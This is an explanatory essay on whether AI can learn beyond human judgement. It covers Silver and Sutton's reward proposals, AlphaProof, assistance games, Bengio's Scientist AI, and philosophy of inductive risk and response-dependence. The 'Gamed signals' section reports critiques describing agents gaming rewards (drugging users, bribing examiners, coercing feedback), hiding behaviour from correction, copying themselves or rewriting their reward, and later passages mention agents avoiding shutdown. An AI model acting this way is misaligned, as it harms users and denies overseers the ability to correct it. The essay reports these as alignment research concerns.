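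Early verdicts do have a use when consequences are slow to arrive, as the labellers' credit for near-overtaking in Enduro showed. Reinforcement learning has its own tool for this, called a value function, which estimates from the present situation how much reward will follow. Silver and Sutton observe that RLHF sidestepped value functions by putting human experts in their place. A standard way to learn one, called temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate with the help of the next:

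new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received + next estimate − old estimate)

The number α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a Go program estimates its chance of winning at 30%, and after the next move estimates it at 50%. With no reward yet and α = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 32%. When the game ends, the result supplies the reward, and over many games these results change the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. A value function therefore also judges positions before the outcome is known, but results keep correcting it, which doesn't happen to a reward model trained on raters' early verdicts.

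### AlphaProof and later work

Silver and Sutton's main example of a system that learned beyond human data is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to write proofs for the proof assistant Lean. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated another 100 million by working with Lean. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

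To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind (2024) translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements. AlphaProof searched through possible steps to prove or disprove such statements, and each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the model and prepared it for harder problems. According to Nature Asia, the version in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used 80 million machine-translated statements. A faulty translation does little harm in training, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, even if that differs from the original problem. During the contest, AlphaProof also practised on variations of the contest problems that it had generated.

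No rater had to find these proofs plausible, so a strange-looking step was not penalised if Lean accepted it. But mathematics suits this method unusually well, because the check is quick and covers every step. People also supplied the first proofs and the original problems, and the Olympiad's organisers already knew the answers. DiscoRL is closer to discovery, because it found reinforcement-learning algorithms better than any people had designed. Silver (2025) cited it in the abstract for a talk, *The Era of Experience*, where he called the move from human data to experience "inevitable".

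Silver has since left DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. A person familiar with his thinking told Kahn that the company aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn counts Silver among the purists who think AI will have to discard human knowledge and learn from first principles. This view goes further than the 2025 paper, whose main example started from human proofs.

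Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Four of the six "cofounders" came from DeepMind. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Funding and hiring don't test the ceiling argument. A good test would be a discovery that expert raters had rated poorly in advance.

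Sutton, who says the AI industry has "lost its way", has been promoting a design for an agent called Oak. In his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, he proposed that every part of the agent should keep learning throughout its life and that the agent should continually form its own abstractions.

### How user feedback adjusts the reward

Somebody has to decide which measurements to reward. An agent that maximises the number of steps its user walks doesn't help a user who wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton propose a two-level system in which the agent learns from measured signals, and feedback from the user adjusts which signals count and by how much. To make this adjustment, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. That number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who asks to get fitter,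 or be an exam result for one who is learning Spanish.

Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a simple version with two signals would be

reward = a × (thousands of steps per day) + b × (hours of sleep per night)

Suppose a and b both start at 1. A plan that leads to 15,000 steps and six hours of sleep earns 21 points, while one that leads to 8,000 steps and eight hours of sleep earns 16, so the agent learns to recommend the first. The user then reports feeling exhausted, and the network raises b to 5. The first plan now earns 45 points and the second earns 48, so the agent recommends the second instead. One complaint changed the value of every plan the agent might try, without the user having to compare the two plans, which is why Silver and Sutton think a little human data could support a great deal of independent learning.

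Their proposal therefore keeps human preference at the upper level while removing the human verdict on each action. They describe this level as optimising user feedback, and they add in a footnote that one could see the feedback as the agent's overall objective and the measured signals as a means to it.

The reply works well for goals whose success the user can feel, but less well when the user's feedback is itself a prediction. Someone who wants to be healthy at eighty cannot report after a month whether the plan has succeeded. If that person wrongly thinks lifting weights is a waste of time and complains about it, the network will reduce the reward for muscle strength. The user has then prejudged the plan, and the limits of human knowledge constrain the system again, this time at the upper level. Choosing the signals also takes factual knowledge, such as whether a low resting heart rate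 is a sign of fitness.

### Gamed signals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on this kind of reinforcement learning, agrees that agents will surpass people by learning from experience, but he does not think Silver and Sutton know how to control the result. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) uses their own examples to show how an agent could collect the reward without doing what the user wanted. The agent could fasten the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase hours of sleep, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. In each case the agent changes something measurable in the world, so the reward is grounded, but the user is no better off.

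Silver had discussed a similar worry on Google DeepMind's podcast *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver suggested that an agent with the overall goal of human well-being would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising long before that happened. He added that he did not claim to have the answers, and the paper does not guarantee perfect alignment either.

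Byrnes answers that distress and happiness are signals too. An agent could earn more reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by altering them so that they show less distress. He also doesn't think the two levels help. He pictures the upper level as setting the weights on a hundred measurements. If a very capable agent would behave dangerously under every possible set of weights, no method of choosing the weights would make it safe.

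Developers already deal with gamed rewards by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. In one boat-racing game, an agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. A programmer could fix this by rewarding progress along the course. Byrnes expects such repairs to work for quite a while and to produce impressive and profitable agents. He thinks the repairs will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing. Silver and Sutton also rely on people correcting bad rewards by trial and error, but they concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that reasoning unlike a human's may be harder to interpret.

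One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway before agents can become extremely capable. Byrnes replied that ordinary corrections would probably deal with cheating in the language models of the time, but that he and Silver and Sutton were discussing systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that these failures will become a major problem again because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton's neural network could perhaps interpret a request in words, which would partly answer this objection. But Byrnes thinks adding a learned component changes how an agent games the reward without stopping it.

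His other worry concerns the value function, which is the agent's own estimate of how a plan will turn out. The agent relies on this estimate because it has to choose a plan before any reward arrives. The estimate may be badly wrong for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried, and Silver and Sutton hope for such original plans. Normally the reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself onto other computers or rewritten its own reward.

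Byrnes's most pessimistic prediction is that such agents would not care whether people live or die. That prediction assumes that agents become much more capable than those of 2025 and that no one finds a reward that makes them care. The objection about gaming doesn't depend on either assumption, and it applies directly to discovery. An agent rewarded by a materials simulator may find an error in the simulator before it finds a stronger material.

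Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, because an agent would gain less from elaborate schemes. Byrnes notes that researchers at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA for this purpose, and that they try to avoid effective strategies that people cannot understand. Silver and Sutton want agents to find such strategies. Byrnes thinks the ability to find them improves performance but makes agents less safe, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will probably need long-term goals.

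### Slow or missing signals

For many scientific questions, no quick measurement can serve as a reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even a well-designed drug needs real-world trials, and they suggest that the time such trials take could slow AI systems' self-improvement. These delays also slow learning, since an agent that waits years for each reward gets few of them.

A different problem with using carbon dioxide levels as a reward, one of their own examples, is that a good idea and a useless one would get practically the same reward. Suppose an agent's advice prevents a million tonnes of emissions. One part per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs nearly eight billion tonnes, so the advice lowers the concentration by about 0.0001 parts per million, while the seasons alone change it by several parts per million in much of the northern hemisphere. Engineers could reward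 the emissions saved instead, but then someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

Silver and Sutton propose handling slow rewards with better prediction. They want value functions that can learn from long, unfinished sequences of events, and world models that predict how the agent's actions will change its surroundings. With a good world model, an agent could compare a thousand drug candidates and send only the best few to trial. But the model's predictions come from past experience, so they are likely to be least reliable for a drug that works in a new way.

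Some aims of science are also missing from their long list of signals. A telescope can measure a planet's position, but no instrument measures whether a theory explains the planet's orbit well, or whether a young field deserves another ten years of work. An agent could earn rewards for a stand-in, such as the number of successful predictions or later citations, but someone would have to decide beforehand that the stand-in was a good one.

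## The view that preferences can set goals but not beliefs

On a third view, people's preferences may decide what an AI system works towards, but its beliefs should depend only on evidence. Silver and Sutton would let a user's complaints change an agent's reward, so a user who wrongly thinks lifting weights is a waste of time could spoil a good fitness plan. Under the third view, the agent would still work towards the user's goal of being healthy but ignore the user's opinion of lifting weights.

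Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, already keeps the two apart. It scores an action by its expected utility:

expected utility = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

An outcome's utility measures how much someone wants it, while its probability should not depend on anyone's wishes. But a person choosing between two treatments combines utility and probability, then reports only which treatment they chose. RLHF learns only from that choice.

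### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out three principles for AI systems in *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. Russell means preferences about how people's whole lives and futures go, which is much broader than a choice between two answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, had already expressed the idea mathematically as a game in which a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

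Suppose a patient has an infection that injections cure 70% of the time. The patient asks for tablets, which are useless, although 20% of patients recover without any treatment. Perhaps the patient wants to recover and believes in the tablets, or perhaps the patient cares more about avoiding needles. Before the request, the machine gives these two possibilities 90% and 10%. It also knows that 80% of patients who mainly want to recover believe in the tablets and would ask for them, while a patient who cannot bear needles certainly would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

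P(wants to recover | asks for tablets) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 88%

The request has barely changed the machine's estimate of what the patient wants, and it hasn't changed its estimate of whether the tablets work.

If a recovery is worth 10 points and injections subtract 8 points for a patient who cannot bear them, giving the injections immediately is worth about 6.0 points on average. Giving the tablets, as a system trained only to satisfy requests would do, is worth 2. The machine can do better by first asking, "Would you still want the tablets if they didn't work?" If the patient answers truthfully, the average rises to about 6.4, so the machine should ask unless the burden of asking outweighs this gain of about 0.4 points.

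The weak point is the 80%. If the machine assumed that patients know which drugs work, it might expect only 5% of those who mainly want to recover to ask for tablets. The same request would then lower the 90% to 31%, and the machine would conclude that the patient probably hates needles. Observing more behaviour may not settle the matter, because different combinations of beliefs and wishes can produce the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve this either. Even the absurd hypothesis that people try to get what they least want can fit the same data.

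RLHF makes an assumption about people's errors too. Tan and colleagues give the usual model of human choice, known as Boltzmann rationality, in which

P(choosing an option) is proportional to exp(k × expected utility of the option)

If k is zero, the person chooses at random, and as k grows, the person chooses the best option more reliably. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for random slips but not for a patient who is confidently wrong about tablets.

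The problem matters more as machines learn more. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that uncertainty about human preferences can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. That reason weakens if the people often choose badly by their own standards. A machine that knows far more medicine than its users will often see them make mistakes, so it needs to distinguish choices based on false beliefs about a drug from choices based on preferences, such as a dislike of needles.

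### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build a system that has beliefs but no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Given a question and background information, it would estimate the probability that a particular answer is true. The researchers worry that systems trained to imitate people or to earn rewards may pick up goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. Their proposal is nearly the opposite of Silver and Sutton's, though both groups distrust human verdicts as a guide to the truth.

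Training aims at the result that Bayes' rule would give:

P(theory | data) is proportional to P(data | theory) × P(theory)

P(data | theory) measures how well the theory predicts the data. P(theory) is the prior, the theory's probability before the data come in, and it is higher for theories with shorter descriptions. Adding ten bits to a theory's description makes its prior 1,024 times smaller, so the longer theory has to predict the data better to end up equally probable. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of many theories, weighting each by its probability, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

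Most of the available data, however, is human writing, which is full of mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting it before training, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a thousand web pages say that humid air is heavier than dry air, the system learns for certain only that they say so. During training, it must also consider possible explanations for why people make the claim. One is that the claim is true. Another is that humid air feels heavy, and density measurements would favour that explanation.

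The system treats published scientific theories the same way. It counts expert agreement as evidence, but it could disagree with nearly every expert without penalty if direct observations supported a different conclusion. Some sentences, such as "red is the best colour", may have no truth apart from people's responses, and the system only records who said them. Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it would discover moral truths.

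They also require that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. RLHF violates this requirement when it rewards an answer for pleasing a judge. Under this requirement, whether a forecast pleases its readers or changes events cannot affect the system's current training, although engineers can add later observations to the data for a new version.

According to the 2025 paper, a system without goals can still propose experiments by calculating how much each would probably reveal about competing theories. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally probable. An experiment can't help choose between them if both predict the same result. If a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the experiment provides about 0.53 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle the question. There are too many possible experiments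 to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative ones more often. A second network, trained on simulated results, would estimate how much information each experiment provides. Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and people would run the others and add the results to the data.

This approach avoids the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to, because no expert has to find an experiment promising before the system proposes it. But it gives a bit of information about the dust on a shelf the same value as a bit about cancer, so someone still has to decide which theories are worth telling apart.

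People also have to define harm and decide how much risk to accept. An outer program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold that people choose. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Suppose the evidence indicates that releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%. The log-odds would then rise by about 0.7, so the Scaffold would block the answer if the threshold were 0.5 and release it if the threshold were 1.

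Self-fulfilling forecasts are an awkward case for this division. Publishing a warning that a bank will fail may start a run on it, while publishing an assurance that it is sound may keep it open. Either forecast could come true, so the choice of which to publish cannot rest on evidence alone. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scaffold choose, using criteria that people have written in advance and can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this keeps the problem of multiple consistent answers in the Scaffold and out of the predictor.

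Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. Its main result so far is a theorem, from the 2026 paper, that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, but nobody can calculate either directly in practice. They have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not supplied a finished algorithm for it, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work.

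LawZero (2026) announced in September that the Canadian and German governments have nevertheless committed up to C$300 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Until then, the case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical.

### Standards in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong source even for an AI system's goals. They call the approach they reject preferentism and break it into four theses:

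1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

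Few researchers defend all four, but Tan and colleagues say most approaches to alignment assume at least two. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Most of the papers never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Tan and colleagues dispute the first thesis by arguing that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, some of which have no common scale. A patient may have no fixed rate for trading a longer life against living at home. They dispute the second by arguing that an agent can be rational without maximising any single utility function, and that expected utility theory does not say which preferences are acceptable. The third thesis doesn't specify a definite target, because one person's preferences change over time and between situations. The problem with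 the fourth is that combining preferences hides what people disagree about. Two labellers may agree about which answer is more honest and still disagree about which is better overall.

They propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Their main example is a general-purpose assistant. A good doctor's role includes telling patients the truth about tablets and getting their consent before injections. Neither rule depends on working out the patient's utility function.

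A scientific investigator would need different standards. The sociologist Robert Merton described several in 1942, including sharing results, judging claims without regard to who makes them, and exposing every claim to organised criticism. More specific standards include reporting failed experiments and never inventing data. Such standards would help a judge who knows less than the system, because many of them concern conduct. A laboratory manager who cannot tell whether a new theory of superconductivity is right can still check the logs to see whether the system reported all twenty of its experiments or only the three that worked. The standards may also require the system to give its sponsor bad news, which ordinary preference training could discourage.

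Researchers have begun to test AI systems for this kind of conduct. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gives a language model basic research tools, such as code execution and file access, and presents it with dilemmas about academic integrity. It adds no safeguards, so the model's behaviour reflects its training alone. A model could pass every such test and still be wrong about superconductivity, since honest researchers are often wrong.

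Standards of conduct also contain beliefs. The rule that a drug trial needs an untreated or differently treated group exists because doctors learned that many patients recover without the drug. If an AI system found a better way to test drugs, the agreed standards might forbid it, and the people who would have to change those standards would know less than the system. General standards, such as "report what you did and why", probably pose less of this risk than detailed rules about method.

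### Choosing what to study

A laboratory's choice of research questions usually contains predictions as well as goals. A director who prefers sodium batteries to lithium ones may want cheaper materials, or may expect sodium to work better. On the view that preferences set only goals, an AI system should accept the first reason and test the second against evidence. It could tell which reason applies by asking the director, "If both worked equally well, which would you rather have?"

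Separating goals from beliefs is harder in basic research, where nobody can list the possible results in advance. Scientists often rely on a learned taste for promising ideas, and they cannot easily divide that taste into what they want and what they expect.

A goal can also rest on a false belief. In the 1880s, physicists wanted to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the substance they thought carried light. There is no ether, so no machine could have satisfied that preference as stated. A machine would have had to work out their more fundamental goal, which was presumably to understand how light travels. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper on artificial agents. The problem doesn't refute the division between goals and beliefs, which allows beliefs to reshape goals and rules out only the reverse. But people may need to revise their goals after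 a discovery, and a system that knows more than they do may have to explain why.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values affect what scientists accept as true. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so to accept one, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

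A simple version of the calculation says to accept a hypothesis if its probability is greater than

cost of wrongly accepting it / (cost of wrongly accepting it + cost of wrongly rejecting it)

If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly throwing it away, the threshold for accepting that it is safe is a probability of 99%. If wrongly passing the buckles is three times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, the threshold for accepting that they are sound is 75%. Two scientists could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to accept the hypothesis, if they differ on how bad each error would be.

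Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities for other people to act on. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a single decision about whether it is safe enough wouldn't suit both uses. Scientist AI follows Jeffrey's advice closely, since its predictor reports a probability and people set the threshold.

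Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey disagreed, because being 95% confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right about an ideal reasoner. But real scientists and computers have to stop calculating at some point, and it makes sense to check more carefully when more is at stake. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. People's concerns therefore influence which of the system's estimates are most accurate, but they give the system no reason to make an estimate higher or lower than the evidence supports.

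Isaac Levi gave a different reply in 1960, arguing that scientists can accept hypotheses by standards that serve the search for truth, without considering the practical consequences of error in each case. For example, particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. They apply that rule whether or not the particle has a practical use. The rule resembles the agreed standards that Tan and colleagues want, but it still reflects a judgment that a false discovery is much worse than a delayed one.

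Heather Douglas found value judgments at an even earlier stage, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from dioxin-exposed rats three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. A pathologist who is more worried about missing a cancer has a reason to call a borderline slide malignant. Anyone who calculates the probability that dioxin causes cancer starts from those counts, so reporting a probability does not remove the judgment.

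Contextualization could help here. Scientist AI could store the images as data and each verdict as a named pathologist's statement, then estimate how cautious each pathologist was. Engineers would still have to decide which instruments are reliable enough for their readings to count as facts.

In a later book, Douglas proposed a limit on the role of values that preserves much of the division. Values may influence how much evidence people demand before they accept a claim, but they must never count as evidence for it. For example, a patient who fears needles has a good reason to want stronger evidence before agreeing to injections, but that fear is not evidence that tablets work. Ordinary preference training does not enforce this limit. If the patient's fear leads them to choose answers that recommend tablets, the reward model may also learn to favour answers that say the tablets are effective.

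## Do preferences make anything true?

Patients who fear needles may prefer tablets, but their preference doesn't make tablets work. Some facts, however, depend only on preferences. If most diners choose the lemon tart, it is the most popular dessert. If all facts were like that, human judges could never be mistaken, and a system that knew more than they did would have nothing to correct.

### Protagoras and the measure of all things

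Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, opened a book with the claim that man is the measure of all things. The book is lost, and the fullest discussion of the claim is in Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue written after Protagoras died. Socrates, the main speaker, takes the claim to mean that things are, for each person, as they seem to that person. If a wind feels cold to one person and mild to another, it is cold for one and mild for the other, and neither is wrong. He applies the claim to cities too, so if a city considers a practice just, the practice is just for that city for as long as the city considers it so.

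If every opinion is already true, nobody needs a teacher, yet Protagoras charged high fees for teaching. Plato has him answer with a comparison to medicine. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one. The sick man isn't mistaken, but he is worse off, and a doctor can use drugs to change how things seem to him. A teacher does the same with words. In Harold Fowler's 1921 translation, the pupil's new thoughts are "better than the others, but in no wise truer". An engineer who trained a chatbot only to satisfy users, and thought there was no further question of whether it was right, would be taking much the same view.

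Socrates turns the claim against itself. Most people believe that some opinions are false, so they think Protagoras is wrong. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out the apparent argument in four steps:

1. Every judgement is true.
2. Someone judges that statement 1 is false.
3. So it is true that statement 1 is false.
4. So statement 1 is false.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that every opinion is simply true. But Protagoras said that an opinion is true *for* the person who holds it. Once "for" is included, the argument shows only that his claim is false for his opponents, which he can accept.

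Scholars have long disagreed about whether Plato had an answer to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, Myles Burnyeat, Nicholas Denyer and David Sedley have reconstructed Plato's argument so that it is valid. John McDowell and David Bostock think it shows that Protagoras defeats his own purpose, but not that he contradicts himself. Erginel argues that relativism about truth must either refute itself or break the rules of rational discussion in some other way.

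McDowell and Bostock's more modest conclusion seems safe. If Protagoras's claim is true only for him, he has told other people something about himself but given them no reason to agree. Similarly, defending a labeller's verdict as "true for the labeller" gives no one else a reason to rely on it.

### The argument from predictions

Socrates's other reply, which concerns the future, is probably stronger. In *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, Keeling (2020) notes that Aristotle approved of it and that Sedley called it the "decisive knockout blow against Protagoras".

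If a patient expects to have a fever tomorrow and a doctor disagrees, they can't both be right. Plato adds that a wine grower can predict better than a musician whether a wine will be sweet, and that a musician can predict better than a gymnastics trainer what will sound in tune, even to the trainer. While a banquet is still cooking, the cook can judge better than an untrained guest how much the guest will enjoy it.

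These examples are well chosen because each prediction is about how things will seem to someone, so the argument doesn't assume any truth beyond people's experiences. Keeling illustrates this with a drinker who expects a wine to taste dry and a vintner who expects it to taste sweet to that drinker. If the drinker's belief guarantees that the wine will taste dry, the vintner has no expertise to offer. If it tastes sweet, the drinker had a false belief about their own experience. The vintner could persuade the drinker before the tasting, but the original prediction would still have been false.

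Protagoras could escape the argument by denying that anyone is an expert, but this would conflict with his charging people for knowing better than they did which speeches would persuade a jury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could instead treat the person who made the prediction and the person who tastes the wine as different selves, each right at the time. Keeling replies that a vintner then couldn't predict how the wine would taste to this particular customer, so there would again be no experts. Someone can still resist the argument by giving up both experts and persons who last over time, but those are large concessions.

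Socrates admits that it is harder to prove people wrong about what they are feeling now. A cook can predict better than a guest how much the guest will enjoy dinner, but after the meal the guest is the final judge of whether he enjoyed it. Silver and Sutton made the same distinction when they counted a report from someone who had eaten a cake as grounded and a pastry chef's forecast as prejudgement.

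The argument also applies to a system whose only purpose is to please people. Keeling points out that an expert who wants to produce what people prefer needs beliefs that are more likely to be true. If a reward model scores one answer higher but people choose the other, its prediction was false, even if the engineers liked that prediction.

### Which comes first, the approval or the fact?

In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a self-assured religious expert, what holiness is. Euthyphro eventually says that it is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether they are holy because the gods love them. Euthyphro thinks the gods love them because they are holy. But then the things must already be holy, so the gods' love can't be what makes them holy.

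Two people could agree that an excellent panel of judges always prefers the better answer and still disagree about why. The panel's preference might make the answer better, as customers' choices make a dessert popular, or the panel might detect which answer is better, as a thermometer detects temperature. A perfect record in past tests fits both explanations. They differ over unfamiliar answers, including all new discoveries, because a panel that only detects which answer is better can get those wrong.

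Philosophers now usually discuss this with a schema:

x is C if and only if suitable people, in suitable conditions, judge x to be C

The schema requires only that the judgement and the fact go together. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for cases where the connection with people's responses is part of what C is. In a later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, a property is response-dependent if having it necessarily goes with being disposed to produce a certain response in people under certain conditions. This connection must also be knowable a priori, meaning by thinking about the concept without doing experiments. Something can be disposed to produce a response that never happens, just as sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. A joke can therefore be funny before anyone has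 told it.

Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, proposed a test for deciding whether the judgement fixes the fact or only tracks it. For the judgement to fix the fact, he requires that:

- anyone who understands C can know a priori that the schema holds;
- the suitable conditions say something definite, and don't amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly";
- the conditions don't take for granted any facts about which things are C;
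- nothing else explains the match between judgement and fact better.

Wright includes the last requirement because of cases like pain. People who think they are in pain are almost always right because they feel it, but their judgement doesn't create the pain.

On Wright's account, colour passes the test. The conditions for judging it are that someone with normal eyesight looks attentively at an object in plain view, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. These conditions can be stated without saying which things are red. Shape fails because you have to walk round an object to judge whether it is pear-shaped, and it must keep its shape while you do. That last condition assumes the shape is already settled. Several people could avoid this problem by looking from different sides at once, but measurement could still show that they were all wrong. People had to learn from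 experience that careful looking and careful measuring usually agree about shape.

The schema had to be revised because setting up the conditions for a judgement can change the thing being judged. For example, a red chameleon might be sitting on a green carpet in the dark. When you switch on the light to look at it, it turns green, so the original schema implies that it wasn't red in the dark. Wright therefore applies the schema only when the conditions already hold. Preferences can raise the same problem, since asking someone to choose between two sofas may create the preference that the question was meant to record.

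Johnston doubted that even colour is response-dependent. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, explains why. "John believes the apple is red because it is red" seems to be a real explanation. If being red were equivalent to being judged red in good conditions, we could swap one description for the other and get something like "John believes the apple is red because, in conditions like his, people believe it is red", which doesn't give a cause of John's belief. Socrates used a similar argument against Euthyphro. By contrast, "the fish made her feel sick because it was nauseating" explains nothing even before a swap, so "nauseating" can be response-dependent without this problem.

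The argument assumes we can swap equivalent descriptions inside an explanation, and some philosophers deny that we always can. The argument still provides a useful rough test. If people judge something to be C *because* it is C, their judgement is probably tracking a fact.

### Jokes, answers, laws and electrons

Being funny is one of the best candidates for a property that people's responses create. If no possible audience would be amused by a joke, it is hard to see what could make it funny. A suitable audience knows the language, understands the references and hasn't heard the joke before. A labeller who has already rated two hundred jokes that afternoon is probably not a suitable audience.

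But the conditions can't require a good sense of humour, because we could only tell who has one if we already knew which jokes are funny. Without that requirement, people who meet the conditions will laugh at different things. Wright discusses this kind of disagreement in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb* (2006). When two people disagree about whether rhubarb is delicious, there may be a hidden fact about who is right, or a fact that depends on people's responses. They may be expressing likes and dislikes without stating anything true or false. Or each may be talking only about their own taste, but then it is odd that people tend to back down when enough others disagree with them.

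On all of these readings except the one with a hidden fact, no expert could discover that a joke was hilarious if no suitable listener found it funny. Preferences could therefore train a system to be funnier than any human comedian, with human laughter as the test. The system might also get more laughs by making people easier to amuse. Wright denies that colours would change if everyone went colour-blind, because the judgements that count are those of normal observers as they actually are. If "funny" works the same way, a system can't make its jokes funnier by changing the audience. But audiences also learn to appreciate new kinds of comedy, and then we tend to think that they have discovered something.

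A helpful answer is a mixed case. Suppose someone wants to get candle wax out of a carpet, preferably without buying a solvent. Those wishes determine what would count as helping, but nobody's approval can change whether the suggested method lifts the wax or scorches the carpet. If the reader judges the answer on reading it, the schema is false, because a clear and friendly answer that ruins the carpet will get a high rating. The schema does much better if the reader judges after trying the method, because by then they have seen what it did to the carpet. Helpfulness also fails the rough test drawn from Johnston's argument, since "she liked the answer because it had helped" is a good explanation.

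A vote can make a bill into a law, but it doesn't settle whether the law is just. In a 1959 Swiss referendum open only to men, about two-thirds of voters rejected giving women the vote in federal elections. Twelve years later, a similar majority of men approved it. Anyone who thinks a law is just because suitable judges approve it has to decide whether the men of 1959 were suitable, or whether any group that excluded women could be. To decide that, they already have to answer the question about justice that the men were voting on.

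Wright ran into this problem with a simpler example, the judgement that a remark by Jones was "culpably insensitive". A good judge must know Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could have foreseen, and make no mistakes of fact or logic. The judge must also have the right moral principles or feelings. This last condition presupposes moral facts, so the judgement can't create them. Wright didn't conclude that justice is like shape either, because moral qualities don't interact with other things as shapes do, and nobody has explained how people could detect them.

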